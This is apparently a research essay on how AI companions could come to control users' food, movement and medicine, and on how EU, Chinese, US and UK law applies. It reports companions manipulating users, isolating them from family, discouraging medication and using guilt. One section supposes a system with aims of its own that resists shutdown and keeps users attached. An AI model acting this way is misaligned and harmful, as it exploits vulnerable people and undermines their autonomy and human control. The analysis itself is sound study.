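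Rating errors also matter because severe cases are so rare. Claude's ratings were within one level of human ratings more than 95% of the time, but if it wrongly rated one harmless conversation in 2,000 as severe, those mistakes would make up about two thirds of the study's severe cases of reality distortion. The study must also have missed some harm, because people who regret following a chatbot's advice don't always go back and tell it.

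About 5% of conversations on health and wellness had at least moderate potential to disempower the user, compared with less than 1% of those on software. Most of the regretted actions the researchers describe were messages to partners, former partners or relatives. But some users let Claude make everyday decisions about their bodies, asking questions such as "should I shower or eat first". Others called it "Master" and asked its permission for routine decisions. Some of this was role-play, and these users asked for direction rather than having it forced on them.

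Among conversations with at least moderate potential for harm, signs of actual harm were more common when the user seemed more attached. Of the four risk factors in the study, attachment and treating Claude as an authority were the most strongly linked to harm. The study provides the largest body of evidence that attachment is associated with harmful influence, but it doesn't show that attachment causes it. The ratings for attachment and harm came from the same transcripts, and people who write openly about their feelings may be more likely to reveal both.

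The problem may be growing. In conversations that users sent to Anthropic as feedback, moderate or severe potential became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, though the people who send feedback may have changed. Users also gave conversations with this potential a thumbs-up more often than average, which is another reason to be wary of training on such ratings.

### Overreliance on companion apps

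About 40% of the Claude conversations were about software, so the rates may be higher on apps that people use for company. *From Reliance to Overreliance* examines 114 conversations that 110 adults had with characters on Character.AI and Replika and donated to research. In 63.2% of the conversations, annotators found at least one of 14 behaviours that can indicate overreliance, which the study defines as reliance that becomes intense, compulsive or exclusive, or reduces a person's autonomy.

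That figure is less alarming than it sounds because the most widespread behaviour was treating the AI as a genuine companion, for instance by asking a character about its life as a spy. Letting the AI settle emotional questions is more worrying, and it appeared in 13 of the 114 conversations (11%). Five conversations contained 61% of the messages that showed any sign of overreliance, which supports the idea that a small group of users bears most of the risk.

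The researchers counted harm separately, and only when the conversation linked it to the AI. They found harm in 12 conversations (10.5%), mostly negative emotions and dependence on the companion. One woman felt guilty about not making enough time for her companion. Another told a character that she would hold it responsible if she broke up with her boyfriend and everything went badly. Two conversations showed a loss of autonomy. None of the 22 kinds of harm they found was specifically about food, movement or medicine. But the users chose whether to donate their chats, and someone whose companion controlled their diet might well have kept theirs private.

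Companies could use software to look for such users. The researchers found that openly available language models recognised 12 of the 14 behaviours satisfactorily in a test where one message in five was a true example. In the actual conversations, emotional deference appeared in fewer than one message in 100. If the best detector for it produced as many false alarms as misses in the test, about three quarters of its alarms would be false at that lower rate. It might do somewhat better in practice, because the researchers deliberately included confusing messages in the test. They recommend responding to repeated patterns instead of single messages.

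### No known case with a lock or a pump

In all the cases above, the chatbot made suggestions and the user carried them out. Torres stopped taking his pills, and Wongbandue packed his suitcase. There appears to be no documented case in which a companion device physically controlled someone's food, movement or medicine, for example through a lock, pill dispenser or pump.

Devices that act on the body have hurt people without an AI companion being involved. In 2024, the US Food and Drug Administration announced the recall of a phone app for Tandem's insulin pumps because a fault in the app could drain the pump's battery. The company had received 224 reports of injuries, and the fault could harm users whether or not they trusted or liked the app.

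The lack of a documented case is only weak evidence that companion devices are safe, because few people own one that could cause such harm. The known cases also mostly came to light because something dramatic happened and someone had a transcript. If a companion gradually ordered less food for a person with dementia who lived alone, relatives and doctors might attribute the weight loss to age or illness and never check the shopping orders.

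## How could help with health turn into control, and who would hold it?

No AI companion is known to have taken over a person's food, movement and medicine together, but several of the steps that could lead there have happened separately. The table puts the steps into one story about Ruth. A step is "observed" if users of real products have gone through it, "shown in part" if something close to it has happened, and "conjectured" if there is no known case.

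| Step | What happens to Ruth | Status |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Her doctor wants her blood pressure down, so she asks the companion to get her walking and remind her about her tablets | Observed |
| 2 | She talks to it every evening, tells it things she tells nobody else and grows attached | Observed |
| 3 | It is affectionate on days when she walks and cold on days when she doesn't | Shown in part |
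| 4 | It plays down her doctor's advice and her sister's worries | Shown in part |
| 5 | She lets it do her shopping, manage her appointments and run a pill dispenser | Shown in part |
| 6 | Leaving would cost her the companion, her health records and her daily routine, all at once | Conjectured |

Many people ask a chatbot about their health and many confide in one, and neither of these first two steps is a problem in itself. In *From Reliance to Overreliance*, users talked about their private lives in 35 of the 114 conversations and, once they had started, did so about 17 times each on average. A student in *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* told her companion she was afraid of dying alone with her cats, and it replied that she had it for company. She said this was when it stopped seeming like a tool and began to seem like a person. In *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and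 colleagues (2025) call the exploitation of such bonds the "companionship attack vector". They point out that remembering birthdays and family names makes a companion pleasant to talk to and also helps create the bond.

The evidence for the third step comes from arguments about love, not exercise. One companion blocked its user during arguments until she won it back. Tech Policy Press' *New research sheds light on AI companions* summarises an analysis of harmful behaviour by Replika, in which 25.9% of cases involved "relational transgression", a category that includes manipulation and coercive control. That figure is a share of harmful cases, so it doesn't measure how often an ordinary user would encounter such behaviour. The closest example from health is the virtual pet that looked sad in response to teenagers' breakfasts.

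Most companions seem more likely to let Ruth off. Knox and colleagues describe "unconditional amiability", a tendency to like the user whatever they do, and give XiaoIce as an example. When another woman in *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* told her companion that she gave up easily, it said that retreating was "a very smart thing to do", and she trusted it more afterwards. A companion like this might be bad for Ruth's blood pressure, but it wouldn't make her earn its affection.

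Companions have sometimes sided against a user's family or doctor. When the same woman's parents didn't support her going to a concert, her companion said they might not understand how much it meant to her, and promised to stand by her even if nobody else did. ChatGPT reportedly told Eugene Torres to give up his medication and see less of other people. People also sometimes prefer a chatbot's advice without the chatbot encouraging them to. In a British survey of 750 people, the Bennett School of Public Policy (2025) found that about one in five had at least once taken a chatbot's advice on relationships or dating over that of a therapist or trusted friend.

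But companions also send people back to doctors and friends. In *From Reliance to Overreliance*, one encouraged a user to see a therapist, and another told a user to see a doctor if her health got worse. Only five of the 114 conversations included a user suggesting that they didn't need to talk to other people. So the fourth step does happen, but it isn't what companions usually do.

Some AI agents already shop and book appointments, and pill dispensers are sold separately. Leibo and colleagues imagine how someone might gradually hand over more decisions to an AI. It first manages the person's schedule, then drafts their emails and finally suggests their goals, until they only approve its plans. Ruth could do the same. In the first month she reads every grocery order. By the sixth she taps "approve" without looking, and the companion moves a doctor's appointment because it clashes with her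 walk.

Replika and GPT-4o users have already lost companions. Whether they could also lose their records and routine is conjecture, though Knox and colleagues note that there are no industry standards for moving a companion to another platform. If the same account also ran her pill dispenser, Ruth would have to replace the dispenser before she left the companion, because suddenly stopping some blood-pressure medicines is dangerous.

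### How the end compares with coercive control

Anyone investigating a coercive control offence in England and Wales must have regard to the UK government's *Controlling or coercive behaviour* (2023). The signs in the table below come from Gateshead Council's *Controlling or Coercive Behaviour*, which repeats examples from that guidance, from the Crown Prosecution Service's *Controlling or Coercive Behaviour in an Intimate or Family Relationship* and from Coventry City Council's *One minute guide coercive control*.

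| Recognised sign | Ruth after the sixth step |
|---|---|
| Dictating what and when someone eats, and when they sleep | The companion chooses her groceries and sets her bedtime |
| Making someone account for their time, or tracking them | It knows her location and asks where she has been |
| Isolating someone from friends and family | It has persuaded her that her sister doesn't understand her |
| Withholding medicine or giving too much | It could do this through the dispenser, but hasn't |
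| Not letting someone go anywhere alone | It can't stop her unless it also controls the door |
| Threats and intimidation | She dreads its coldness but has no reason to fear violence |

The first three signs are present, and it would take only one mistake or one bad instruction to produce the fourth. Ruth might not see this as control. The Crown Prosecution Service warns that victims may not realise they are being abused. *Same violence, different answer* (2026), a study of how chatbots respond to women facing coercive control, adds that a partner who wants to know where a woman is rarely admits that he wants to control her. He says he loves her or is worried about her, which makes the control harder to recognise. Ruth's companion would have an even more convincing reason to give, because her doctor did tell her to walk more.

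The same acts can also be good care, as when a daughter chooses meals for a mother with dementia and locks away her pills. The difference depends on whether the mother can refuse things without being punished, as far as her illness allows, and whether anyone else can see what is happening. By the sixth step, Ruth can't refuse her companion without being punished, and nobody else can see what it is doing.

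Claire Boine, a law researcher quoted by Scientific American, thinks companions already do things that "would be considered abusive in a human-to-human relationship". An abusive husband usually gets something out of the abuse, but it isn't obvious that a companion gets anything from Ruth's obedience. If anyone benefits, it is more likely to be a person or organisation with access to the companion.

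### The provider

The provider has the most access because it runs the companion and stores its memories. It could make money by keeping Ruth subscribed or by taking a commission on what she eats and where she walks. The best-known precedent for the walks is Pokémon Go, a 2016 phone game in which people walk around real streets to catch cartoon creatures. Its maker, Niantic, began as part of Google.

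Shoshana Zuboff, a professor at Harvard Business School, uses the game as an example of "surveillance capitalism", her term for businesses that profit from predicting and shaping people's behaviour. In an interview quoted by My TechDecisions, she says companies including McDonald's and Starbucks paid the game's makers for "real feet in their restaurants", much as online advertisers pay for clicks. In a passage from her book quoted in *Play or Exploitation?* (Lamerichs, 2019), she calls it "a game about a game". The company was selling visits by players who thought they were hunting creatures. Alnemer's (2025) master's thesis describes how the game uses players' locations and predictive algorithms to guide them through public and private spaces.

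Lamerichs agrees with Zuboff that the company profits from players' data, but says the game also gave people a sense of belonging and created communities on the streets. Saker and Schwartz interviewed 35 businesses that had paid for sponsored locations in the game. The businesses found the advertising rewarding, and the game could serve as an amenity for their customers, perhaps like free wifi. We can't tell from this what the players thought, but someone who wanted a coffee anyway lost nothing by playing the game in the café. The game labelled sponsored locations with the sponsor's name, so players who looked could find out who was paying.

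I think Zuboff is right about the business model, but "control" is too strong a word for what happened to the players. They had chosen a game that sent them places, and they could ignore any stop they liked. The game's effect on how much they walked was also brief. Katherine Howe and colleagues at Harvard found that new players took 955 more steps a day in the first week, but the increase had disappeared by the sixth.

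Pokémon Go shows that a company can charge shops for steering its users to them. A companion could do this less visibly. If a café paid for Ruth's walk to pass its door, she might see only a suggestion from something she thinks of as a friend, with no logo on a map. The provider would have less reason to control the rest of her life, because a customer who feels bullied may cancel.

### Insurers and employers

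An insurer or employer could get access to Ruth's data by offering her a discount. In 2018, the health plan for public employees in West Virginia proposed to charge staff $25 a month more if they didn't take part in a fitness programme that tracked their activity. Teachers were furious, and the state made the programme voluntary. The same year, the news organisation ProPublica reported that breathing machines for sleep apnoea were sending records of patients' use to insurers, and that some insurers refused to pay when patients used the machines too little.

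An insurer's interests partly match Ruth's, since it saves money if she stays well. But a record of every missed walk or tablet could give it a reason to refuse a claim. Neither of these schemes relied on attachment. A companion would add a friendly voice to the financial pressure, and Ruth might tell the companion why she had missed her tablets without realising who else would find out.

### An abusive partner

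An abusive partner needs the fewest of the six steps. He may have set up the account or know the password, and he wants control for its own sake. In 2018, Nellie Bowles of the New York Times reported on abusers who used smart locks, thermostats and cameras against their partners. One woman found that the code for her front door changed every day.

Many companions let the account holder write instructions on how to behave. A husband who holds the account could tell his wife's companion to say she looks tired whenever she plans to see her sister, and then read her replies. She might resist the same remark from him but accept it from the companion. There is no well-documented case of this, though in *Chapter One* a blogger writing as jessmaeve says her partner used everyday AI tools to analyse her and turn his suspicions into "a script of control". Nobody appears to have verified what she says.

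*Agentic Relationship Harm* (Tan, Igarashi and Echizen, 2026) tested an AI agent on 110 prompts, half from people trying to manipulate someone and half from people seeking help against manipulation. In one, the user asks how to keep someone "emotionally hooked" through repeated messages. The agent refused manipulative requests 33.6 percentage points more often with a filter designed for relationships than with only a general instruction to be safe. With only the general instruction, it therefore refused at most about two thirds of them. The agent ran on a small open model, so a leading commercial chatbot might do better, and another AI judged the answers. The harder problem is that many of the requests, such as scheduling a message or remembering what upsets someone, look harmless on their own.

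### Fraudsters and states

A fraudster could steal Ruth's password or run a companion app himself. Workers in romance-baiting scams spend weeks winning each victim's trust, whereas someone who took over Ruth's companion would start with two years of trust. He would also have her secrets. In 2020, a hacker blackmailed patients of Vastaamo, a Finnish psychotherapy company, with their stolen therapy records. Knox and colleagues suggest a stranger kind of extortion, in which criminals copy someone's companion and threaten to torture the copy. The threat would use the same caregiving response that makes people feel guilty about deleting an app. A fraudster would mostly want Ruth's money, so he would be more likely to sell her useless supplements than to control when she sleeps.

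A state could run a health app or force a provider to cooperate, possibly for good reasons. Singapore's government, for example, has rewarded residents for meeting exercise goals on an Apple Watch. But in June 2022, officials in the Chinese city of Zhengzhou misused the country's Covid health codes, which determined whether people could travel and enter buildings. They turned the codes red for more than 1,300 people, many of whom were trying to get their savings back from failing banks. Several officials were later punished. This is the clearest precedent for using a health tool to control movement, and it didn't depend on people being attached to the app.

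### A system with aims of its own

The last possibility is that no person holds the control and the system pursues an aim its makers didn't intend. It would have whatever access Ruth had given it, but it is much less clear why controlling her diet would serve that aim. In the simplest case, a companion rewarded for the number of tablets she takes might, without aiming to harm her, learn to discourage her from asking her doctor whether she still needs them.

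A system that was trying to keep running would have a more direct reason to hold on to her. Knox and colleagues describe an experiment in which people were more likely to leave a small robot switched on if it objected fearfully to being turned off. Researchers had scripted the robot's plea, so the result is evidence of people's sympathy rather than the robot's aims. It does support the worry that people may refuse to switch off a companion they care about even if they believe it is dangerous, which the paper calls the "empathic shutdown problem". This is the most speculative of the possibilities, and there is no known case of a companion managing someone's health for ends of its own.

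### Why most people would get away

Ruth is likely to be protected first by getting bored and no longer wearing the device. In a trial by Eric Finkelstein and colleagues, published in 2016, about one in ten Singapore workers given an activity tracker were still wearing it after a year. People who buy their own probably wear them for longer, but many of them stop too. Boredom is less protection for someone with dementia, because a relative may charge the device and put it on them every morning. Someone with a serious illness may not be free to stop if their insurer wants the data.

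Most of the coaching trials also suggest that prompts lose their effect with repetition. That would protect Ruth up to the fourth step, but a weekly grocery order arrives even if she has stopped listening to the companion. People too ill to shop or cook for themselves are the most exposed, because they have the best reasons to hand over these jobs and the least energy to check how they are done.

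Pressure often makes people angry, and the woman whose companion threatened suicide left it. But anger may not be enough to make someone leave if they have nowhere else to go. One woman in *From Reliance to Overreliance* told her companion that she felt blamed and didn't need rescuing, but she kept asking for its advice and said it felt as though she had no one else to turn to. A small child with a talking toy may not even get angry, because they may not understand that the toy's show of sadness is meant to influence them.

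Other people are the best protection. Ruth's sister could open the fridge, and her doctor could ask why she had missed two appointments. Isolated people lack this protection, and they aren't always old. According to official figures cited by the Bennett School of Public Policy, 7.1% of British adults were chronically lonely in 2023, and people aged 16 to 29 were nearly four times as likely to be chronically lonely as people aged 70 and over. A lonely 22-year-old may look healthy and have no reason to see a doctor for years. The family of a very old person may see the companion as the solution. If it reports every day that their mother has eaten lunch, they may visit less often to check. Parents can take away a child's device, but they have to know about the app first, and J.F.'s mother didn't discover it for months.

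Invented numbers show how much these differences could matter. If one in five users moves on at each of the five moves between steps, about one user in 3,100 reaches the end (0.2 to the power of five). If three in five isolated users move on each time, about one in 13 of them reaches the end. A product could look safe on average and still be dangerous for a small group. The same group may also have the most to gain from a companion, as Chen in Changchun does from hers, so keeping it away from them would also do harm.

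### The weakest link

The third step, where the companion's warmth comes to depend on Ruth's obedience, is the least plausible. No known product does this with health goals, and a company that tried it would risk losing customers. Friendly coaches have had little success getting people to walk more, so withdrawing the friendliness might not work any better.

A companion that was always kind could still end up running Ruth's shopping and her pill dispenser, and she could be seriously harmed if it made a mistake or someone hijacked it. She would depend on it, but she could disobey it without losing its affection. To control her through her attachment, the companion would have to punish her for disobeying.

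Researchers could test whether a health companion is warmer to users who meet their goals, using an audit like the one De Freitas and colleagues ran on how companion apps respond to goodbyes. They could set up several hundred test accounts and feed the companion false step counts. A third of the accounts would meet their daily goal, a third would miss it and a third would have no goal. Raters who didn't know which group an account was in would then score how warm the companion was in conversations about other things, such as the user's family.

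The accounts without a goal show how warm the companion normally is. This baseline is needed because even a good coach is pleased when someone succeeds. If the companion was warmer than usual after a walk and otherwise unchanged, it would only be giving praise. If it was colder after a missed walk than it was to people who had no goal, it would be withholding warmth that users normally get.

Even then, Ruth might ignore the companion's coldness. To know that the step had been passed, researchers would also need to find people who gave in to it, ideally against their own interests. The most worrying evidence would be users who walked on an injured knee, against their doctor's advice to rest, because they wanted the companion to be nice to them again.

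## What do the laws forbid, and where do they fall short?

A companion that punished Ruth for disobeying it might well break a law, but which law depends on where she lives, how old she is and how the company advertises its product. Negreiro and Anaç (2026), writing for the European Parliament's research service in May, found that very few countries had proposed laws on AI companions and that the EU had no law specifically for them. Since then, China's rules have come into force and the European Commission has proposed two new laws.

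Suppose Ruth buys a companion pendant sold as a wellness product and asks it to help her lose weight. Whenever she eats something it advises against, it tells her that it is hurt and had believed in her. She starts skipping meals to please it, and after three months she faints and breaks her wrist. She knows that the pendant is software, and nobody at the company told it to make her feel guilty.

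| Rules | Status in December 2026 | Would they stop the pendant? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act's ban on manipulation | In force | Possibly, because she was badly hurt |
| China's rules on companions | In force | Probably, if the pendant counts as a companion |
| EU KIDS Act | Proposed | No, because Ruth is an adult |
| EU Digital Fairness Act | Proposed | It covers her shopping and subscription more clearly than her meals |
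| Companion laws in California and New York | In force | No, they mainly require notices and a plan for users in crisis |
| Product liability | In force | Not directly, but she might win compensation |
| Medical device rules | In force | Only if the maker intends a medical use |
| Coercive control offence in England and Wales | In force | No, unless a partner or relative used it against her |

### The EU's ban on manipulative AI

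Article 5(1)(a) of the EU's AI Act bans AI systems that use "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques" and distort someone's behaviour by "appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision". The distortion must be material, meaning that the person does something they would not otherwise have done. It must also cause, or be reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. The ban has applied since February 2025, and a company that breaks it can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

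Guilt could count as a manipulative technique even though Ruth notices it. The Act's recitals, the explanatory passages at the start of an EU law, mention people who are aware of a technique but can't resist it. The ban also covers systems that distort behaviour, whether that is their objective or only their effect, so the company can't avoid it just by showing that it meant no harm. In its February 2025 guidelines, the Commission accepts that a system may learn manipulative techniques from its training data or from human feedback.

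It would be harder to prove significant harm before Ruth faints, because for most of the three months a regulator would have seen a woman losing weight, as she had asked to. Her pendant starts out like one example in the guidelines, a therapeutic chatbot that uses subliminal techniques to help people stop smoking. The Commission considers this allowed, because the discomfort is temporary and the benefit to their health outweighs it. The pendant ends up like another example, a wellbeing chatbot that exploits people's vulnerabilities and gets them to exercise without rest or water, which could give someone a heart attack. The Commission considers this banned.

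Article 5(1)(b) bans systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to "age, disability or a specific social or economic situation", again only if they materially distort behaviour and significant harm is likely. The Commission's guidelines exclude loneliness from these vulnerabilities because anyone can be lonely whatever their social or economic position, though exploiting it may still break Article 5(1)(a). Emotional dependence on a companion is presumably excluded for the same reason. Someone with dementia would have a stronger case under Article 5(1)(b), because dementia can be a disability.

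The guidelines don't bind the courts, and no published decision appears to have applied either ban to an AI companion. Roeingh (2026) points out in *Europe Wants to Regulate AI Friends. But How Do You Curb Dependency?* that the EU didn't design Article 5 with relationships between people and chatbots in mind.

The ban also doesn't cover chatbots that only follow fixed if-then rules, because according to Marsfeldt and colleagues, these aren't AI under the Act. If the company's staff had written the guilt messages and a simple rule sent one whenever Ruth recorded eating a biscuit, Article 5 would not apply, although the messages could hurt her just as much.

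### China's rules on dependence

China's rules on human-like AI services, in force since 15 July 2026, forbid AI tools to "induce emotional dependence or addiction", cater to users excessively or damage their real relationships, according to a translation quoted in TechRadar's *‘Being heard and accepted, even by a machine, can be meaningful’*. Companion chatbots must pass a safety evaluation before release, and regulators can suspend those they consider unsafe.

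Yang lists more specific duties. If a user seems too dependent, the provider must display an alert stating that the content comes from an AI. After two hours of continuous use, it must remind the user how long they have been talking. When a user asks to stop, the provider must end the service immediately and may not prolong the conversation to keep them there.

The rule on stopping would outlaw many of the farewells that De Freitas and colleagues recorded, including the promise of "one more thing". The alert and the two-hour reminder would do little for Ruth, because she never thought the pendant was human and it can make a hurtful remark about her lunch in a few seconds. The general ban on inducing dependence is broad enough to cover her. However, the rules apply to services that offer "sustained emotional interaction" and exclude task-oriented ones, so the maker could argue that it sells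 a diet tool. That argument might fail, because Yang mentions exclusions for customer service, work assistance, education and scientific research, but not for health coaching.

### Children first in Europe

The European Commission's *Proposal for EU KIDS Act*, published on 17 September 2026, mainly concerns social media and would stop children under 15 from opening their own accounts. It also covers companions and general chatbots that anyone under 18 can use. As Roeingh explains, Article 14 would require providers to avoid simulating relationships in ways "likely to create emotional dependencies". Providers would also have to assess the risks before release and monitor them afterwards. National Law Review's *EU KIDS Act* puts the maximum fine for companion and chatbot providers at 6% of worldwide annual turnover.

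Mondaq's *EU KIDS Act Would Restrict Social Media Platforms' Access To Children* adds that companions would be off by default, as would the camera, microphone and location on children's profiles. These defaults could matter more for a talking toy than the rule on dependence, because parents can check whether a camera is on but may not notice their child becoming dependent.

Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, presented the law as the end of chatbots acting as "human friends" to minors, according to Euractiv's *L'EU Kids Act vise les chatbots IA trop amicaux*. The text is less strict. Roeingh notes that it doesn't ban emotional engagement or explain how to tell ordinary attachment from dependence. In November 2025, the European Parliament had called for a simpler rule, according to its *Children should be at least 16 to access social media, say MEPs*. The minimum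 age for using companions would be 16, or 13 with parental consent. An age limit would be easier to enforce but wouldn't make companions safer for those old enough to use them.

Providers would also struggle to test for dependence before release. Kirk and colleagues needed about 2,000 adults and four weeks to find a modest effect of warmth on attachment, and a company could hardly run the same experiment on lonely ten-year-olds. Monitoring after release would reveal more, but the proposal exempts micro and small enterprises from it, and many companion apps come from small companies.

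The proposal would also stop companions from using what a child said in earlier conversations, except where safety requires it. This should weaken the bond, since people feel closer to something that remembers them. The exception exists because, as Roeingh points out, a companion that forgot a child's suicidal thoughts overnight would be less safe. A companion that gives advice on food would likewise need to remember that a girl had mentioned making herself sick after meals, and the company would have to decide which other memories safety requires.

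### Protecting adults as consumers

For adults, the Commission proposed the Digital Fairness Act on 11 November 2026. Article 10(1), quoted in EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026), would ban online interfaces designed or run "in a manner that is likely to deceive or manipulate consumers" or "otherwise materially distort" their economic behaviour. Unlike the AI Act's ban, this one would not require significant harm.

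The proposal also defines vulnerability more broadly. It would protect people whose judgement suffers because of their age, a disability or "any specific misfortune or circumstance" that is serious enough. Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, welcome the recognition that personal circumstances can make someone vulnerable. A recent bereavement could qualify, and perhaps severe loneliness.

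Consumer law mostly protects people when they buy, keep or cancel something. Sibony and colleagues explain that the proposal counts continuing to use a service as a transactional decision. A pendant that made Ruth feel guilty about cancelling would therefore probably break the rules. Skipping lunch is not a transaction, but her lawyer could argue that the ban on manipulative interfaces still covers it. The company could reply that the word "otherwise" shows that the whole article is about economic behaviour. This reading seems slightly more natural, though the law could still change before anyone has to settle the question.

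The proposal would deal more clearly with a companion that orders Ruth's food. William Fry's *Digital Fairness Act Targets AI Agents* (2026) explains that such a system would have to ask her at first use whether she wanted to confirm all, some or none of its purchases. If its provider received payment for suggesting a purchase, it would have to tell her and get her agreement. A pendant that earned commission on diet shakes could therefore not order them without her knowledge and agreement. But if Ruth had chosen not to confirm purchases, and the pendant ordered less food without anyone paying it to, these rules would not protect her.

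The two proposals are the first EU legislative texts to include "addictive design" in their operative provisions, according to Fernandes and Palumbo (2026) in *From Buzzword to Legal Category*. For adults, the Digital Fairness Act would require only that users can turn addictive features off. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green member of the European Parliament, calls this a "historic mistake", according to The Brussels Times' *European Commission to better protect consumers from online scams*. Domínguez de Olazábal (2026) argues in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* that this approach leaves too much responsibility with users.

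Their objection is especially strong for companions, because someone who feels guilty about neglecting a companion is unlikely to look for the switch that stops it from acting as if it needs her. It is also unclear whether such a switch would apply to companions. Centrum.cz's *Evropský návrh chce omezit praktiky nutící uživatele trávit na internetu více času* reports that the rules would cover chatbots that encourage repeated conversation, but it doesn't quote a provision that would do this.

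### Notices and crisis plans in the United States

California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, covers chatbots "capable of meeting a user's social needs" and able to sustain a relationship. The operator must tell users that they are talking to an AI if a reasonable person could think otherwise. It must also have a plan for preventing content about suicide and self-harm, including referring users at risk to a crisis service. At least every three hours, the operator must remind users it knows are minors to take a break. People injured by a violation can sue for their losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is more.

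An earlier draft of SB 243 would have required companies to take reasonable steps to stop their chatbots from encouraging more use, but legislators removed this requirement before the bill passed. The final law also exempts voice-controlled speakers that neither sustain a relationship nor tend to provoke an emotional response, so it might not cover a simple smart speaker even if the owner had become attached to it.

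New York's companion law has applied since November 2025. It requires companies to have a plan for dealing with suicidal thoughts and self-harm, and to remind users at least every three hours of continued use that the companion isn't human. Unlike California's reminders, New York's are for adults too. Neither law mentions food. If Ruth told the pendant that she hadn't eaten for two days, the company might have to treat this as self-harm, but it could argue that she was only reporting progress on her diet.

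Newer laws come closer to banning companions from using guilt, but mostly for children. Washington State's House Bill 2225, passed in 2026, restricts manipulative techniques for engaging minors, including simulated distress when a child tries to end a conversation. Legal 500's *Smiling Faces And Safer Online Spaces* (2026) also mentions recent legislation in New Jersey to protect children from chatbots. In 2025, California's governor vetoed a bill that would have kept children away from companions that could foreseeably encourage disordered eating. The governor thought the bill might amount to a ban on teenagers using chatbots.

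These age limits are easier to defend politically than a rule for adults, who are entitled to choose a companion that is bad for them. But Ruth didn't choose to be made to feel guilty, and many of the people most exposed to health companions are old or ill.

### Complaints, fines and lawsuits

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" without a specific law on companions. In January 2025, several advocacy groups asked it to investigate Replika, alleging that the app's marketing misled people and its design encouraged emotional dependence. The FTC does not appear to have ruled on the complaint. In September 2025, it ordered seven companies, including Meta, OpenAI and the owner of Character.AI, to explain how they test companions for harm to children and how they make money from engagement. The orders were part of a study and did not accuse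 the companies of breaking the law.

A practice is unfair only if it causes substantial injury that people can't reasonably avoid and that its benefits don't outweigh. Ruth's broken wrist is a substantial injury. The company would say she could have avoided it by taking off the pendant, so the case might depend on whether it's reasonable to expect someone attached to a companion to do that.

Italy's data protection authority fined Replika's developer €5 million in 2025. It found that the company had no adequate legal basis for using people's data, hadn't properly explained how it used them and had no effective age check. A company could fix all three problems and still make its users dependent. But data protection law would help Ruth in other ways, because her weight and meals are health data. Marsfeldt and colleagues advise companies to get explicit consent before using such data. Ruth could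 withdraw her consent and ask for a copy of the data she had provided, which would make it easier to leave.

Some families have argued in court that a companion's tendency to make people dependent is a product defect. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida allowed a mother's claims against Character.AI to go ahead. The judge treated the app as a product for claims about its design, but not for claims about the ideas its characters expressed. The parties later settled, so no higher court has ruled on that decision.

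Under one common American test, a design is defective if the company could have used a reasonable alternative that avoided the harm. Flourish's companion never used manipulative farewells in the audit, which is fairly good evidence that an alternative exists, though it doesn't show that a diet coach can work without making users feel guilty. Ruth would also have to show that the pendant's guilt trips caused her fall, and the company would point out that plenty of people skip meals on their own. It would be even harder to bring a claim for dependence that caused no injury.

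A new EU directive makes such claims somewhat easier. It counts software as a product and applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It covers medically recognised psychological harm as well as physical injury, and in complex cases a court can presume that a product was defective or caused the harm. Feeling miserable without a companion would not be enough, because that isn't a recognised illness. Compensation comes after the harm, so it would help prevent harm to Ruth only if the prospect of paying made the company more careful.

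### When a coach becomes a medical device

In the EU, whether a product is a medical device depends mainly on what its maker intends it for. Marsfeldt and colleagues give the example of a wooden stick, which is a food accessory in an ice lolly but a medical device if the maker intends it for examining throats. Similarly, a chatbot's advice to take a daily walk is wellness advice if the chatbot is for the public, but may be treatment if it is for stroke survivors.

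A pendant that promised to help people "feel lighter" would probably fall outside the medical device rules. One that told Ruth to cut salt because she has high blood pressure would probably be covered, since it would be applying medical knowledge to her condition. Marsfeldt and colleagues expect a chatbot that supports treatment decisions to belong at least in Class IIa, the second lowest of four risk classes. Its maker would need clinical evidence, a quality management system and a review by an independent body. The chatbot would also count as a high-risk system under the AI Act, which adds duties such as human oversight.

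Few chatbots have been through this process. Marsfeldt and colleagues cite a survey of 1,055 custom health chatbots available in September 2024. None had approval in the EU, the US or Australia, although 59% presented themselves as medical experts. An assistant called Prof. Valmed, which uses documents its makers have vetted, has since become the first Class IIb chatbot.

Regulators decide whether a chatbot qualifies as a medical device by looking at what it is for, so its manner generally doesn't matter unless it suggests medical authority. The wording on the pendant's box therefore counts for more than the guilt that did the damage. If the pendant did qualify, its maker would have to manage the risks of its use, and a good reviewer would ask what it says when someone breaks their diet.

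US regulation also depends on a product's intended use. Since 2016, federal law has excluded from the definition of a medical device software that encourages a healthy lifestyle and is "unrelated to the diagnosis, cure, mitigation, prevention, or treatment" of a disease. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) chooses not to regulate many low-risk wellness products, a policy it extended in January 2026 to some wearables that estimate blood pressure. Under its guidance, a claim to help people keep to a healthy weight is a wellness claim, but a claim to treat obesity or anorexia is not.

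A wellness product can therefore be sold without clinical evidence, and its maker, unlike the maker of a medical device, doesn't have to report injuries to the FDA. If Ruth's pendant had hurt as many people as the faulty app for Tandem's insulin pumps did, there might be no record of the injuries.

### Why laws on coercive control don't fit

The offence in England and Wales covers only partners, former partners and relatives. The pendant isn't a legal person, and although the company is, it has no such relationship with Ruth. A company with millions of users may never have looked at her conversations, so it would also be hard to show that it ought to have known how seriously they affected her.

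Parliament could extend the offence to companies, but it would then have to decide whom to punish. Some remedies, such as an order to stay away from the victim, make little sense for a pendant that she wears by choice. Imprisoning a manager because a model learned to use guilt would be unjust unless the manager knew about it or ignored clear warnings.

Unlike most companion laws, though, the offence covers a pattern of behaviour rather than single acts. Roeingh similarly argues that a companion's individual messages may look harmless even when months of them have made a child dependent. A regulator could likewise examine how a company's companion had affected a user's meals, sleep and friendships over a year.

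### What the rules cost users

China's rules first affected people who wanted to keep their companions. According to Yang, the AI platforms Doubao, Qwen and Yuanbao suspended features that let users create their own characters, including virtual partners and recreations of dead relatives. TechRadar reports that some companies disabled personality features instead of following the rules, and that many users were heartbroken. There seems to be no estimate of how many were seriously distressed or for how long.

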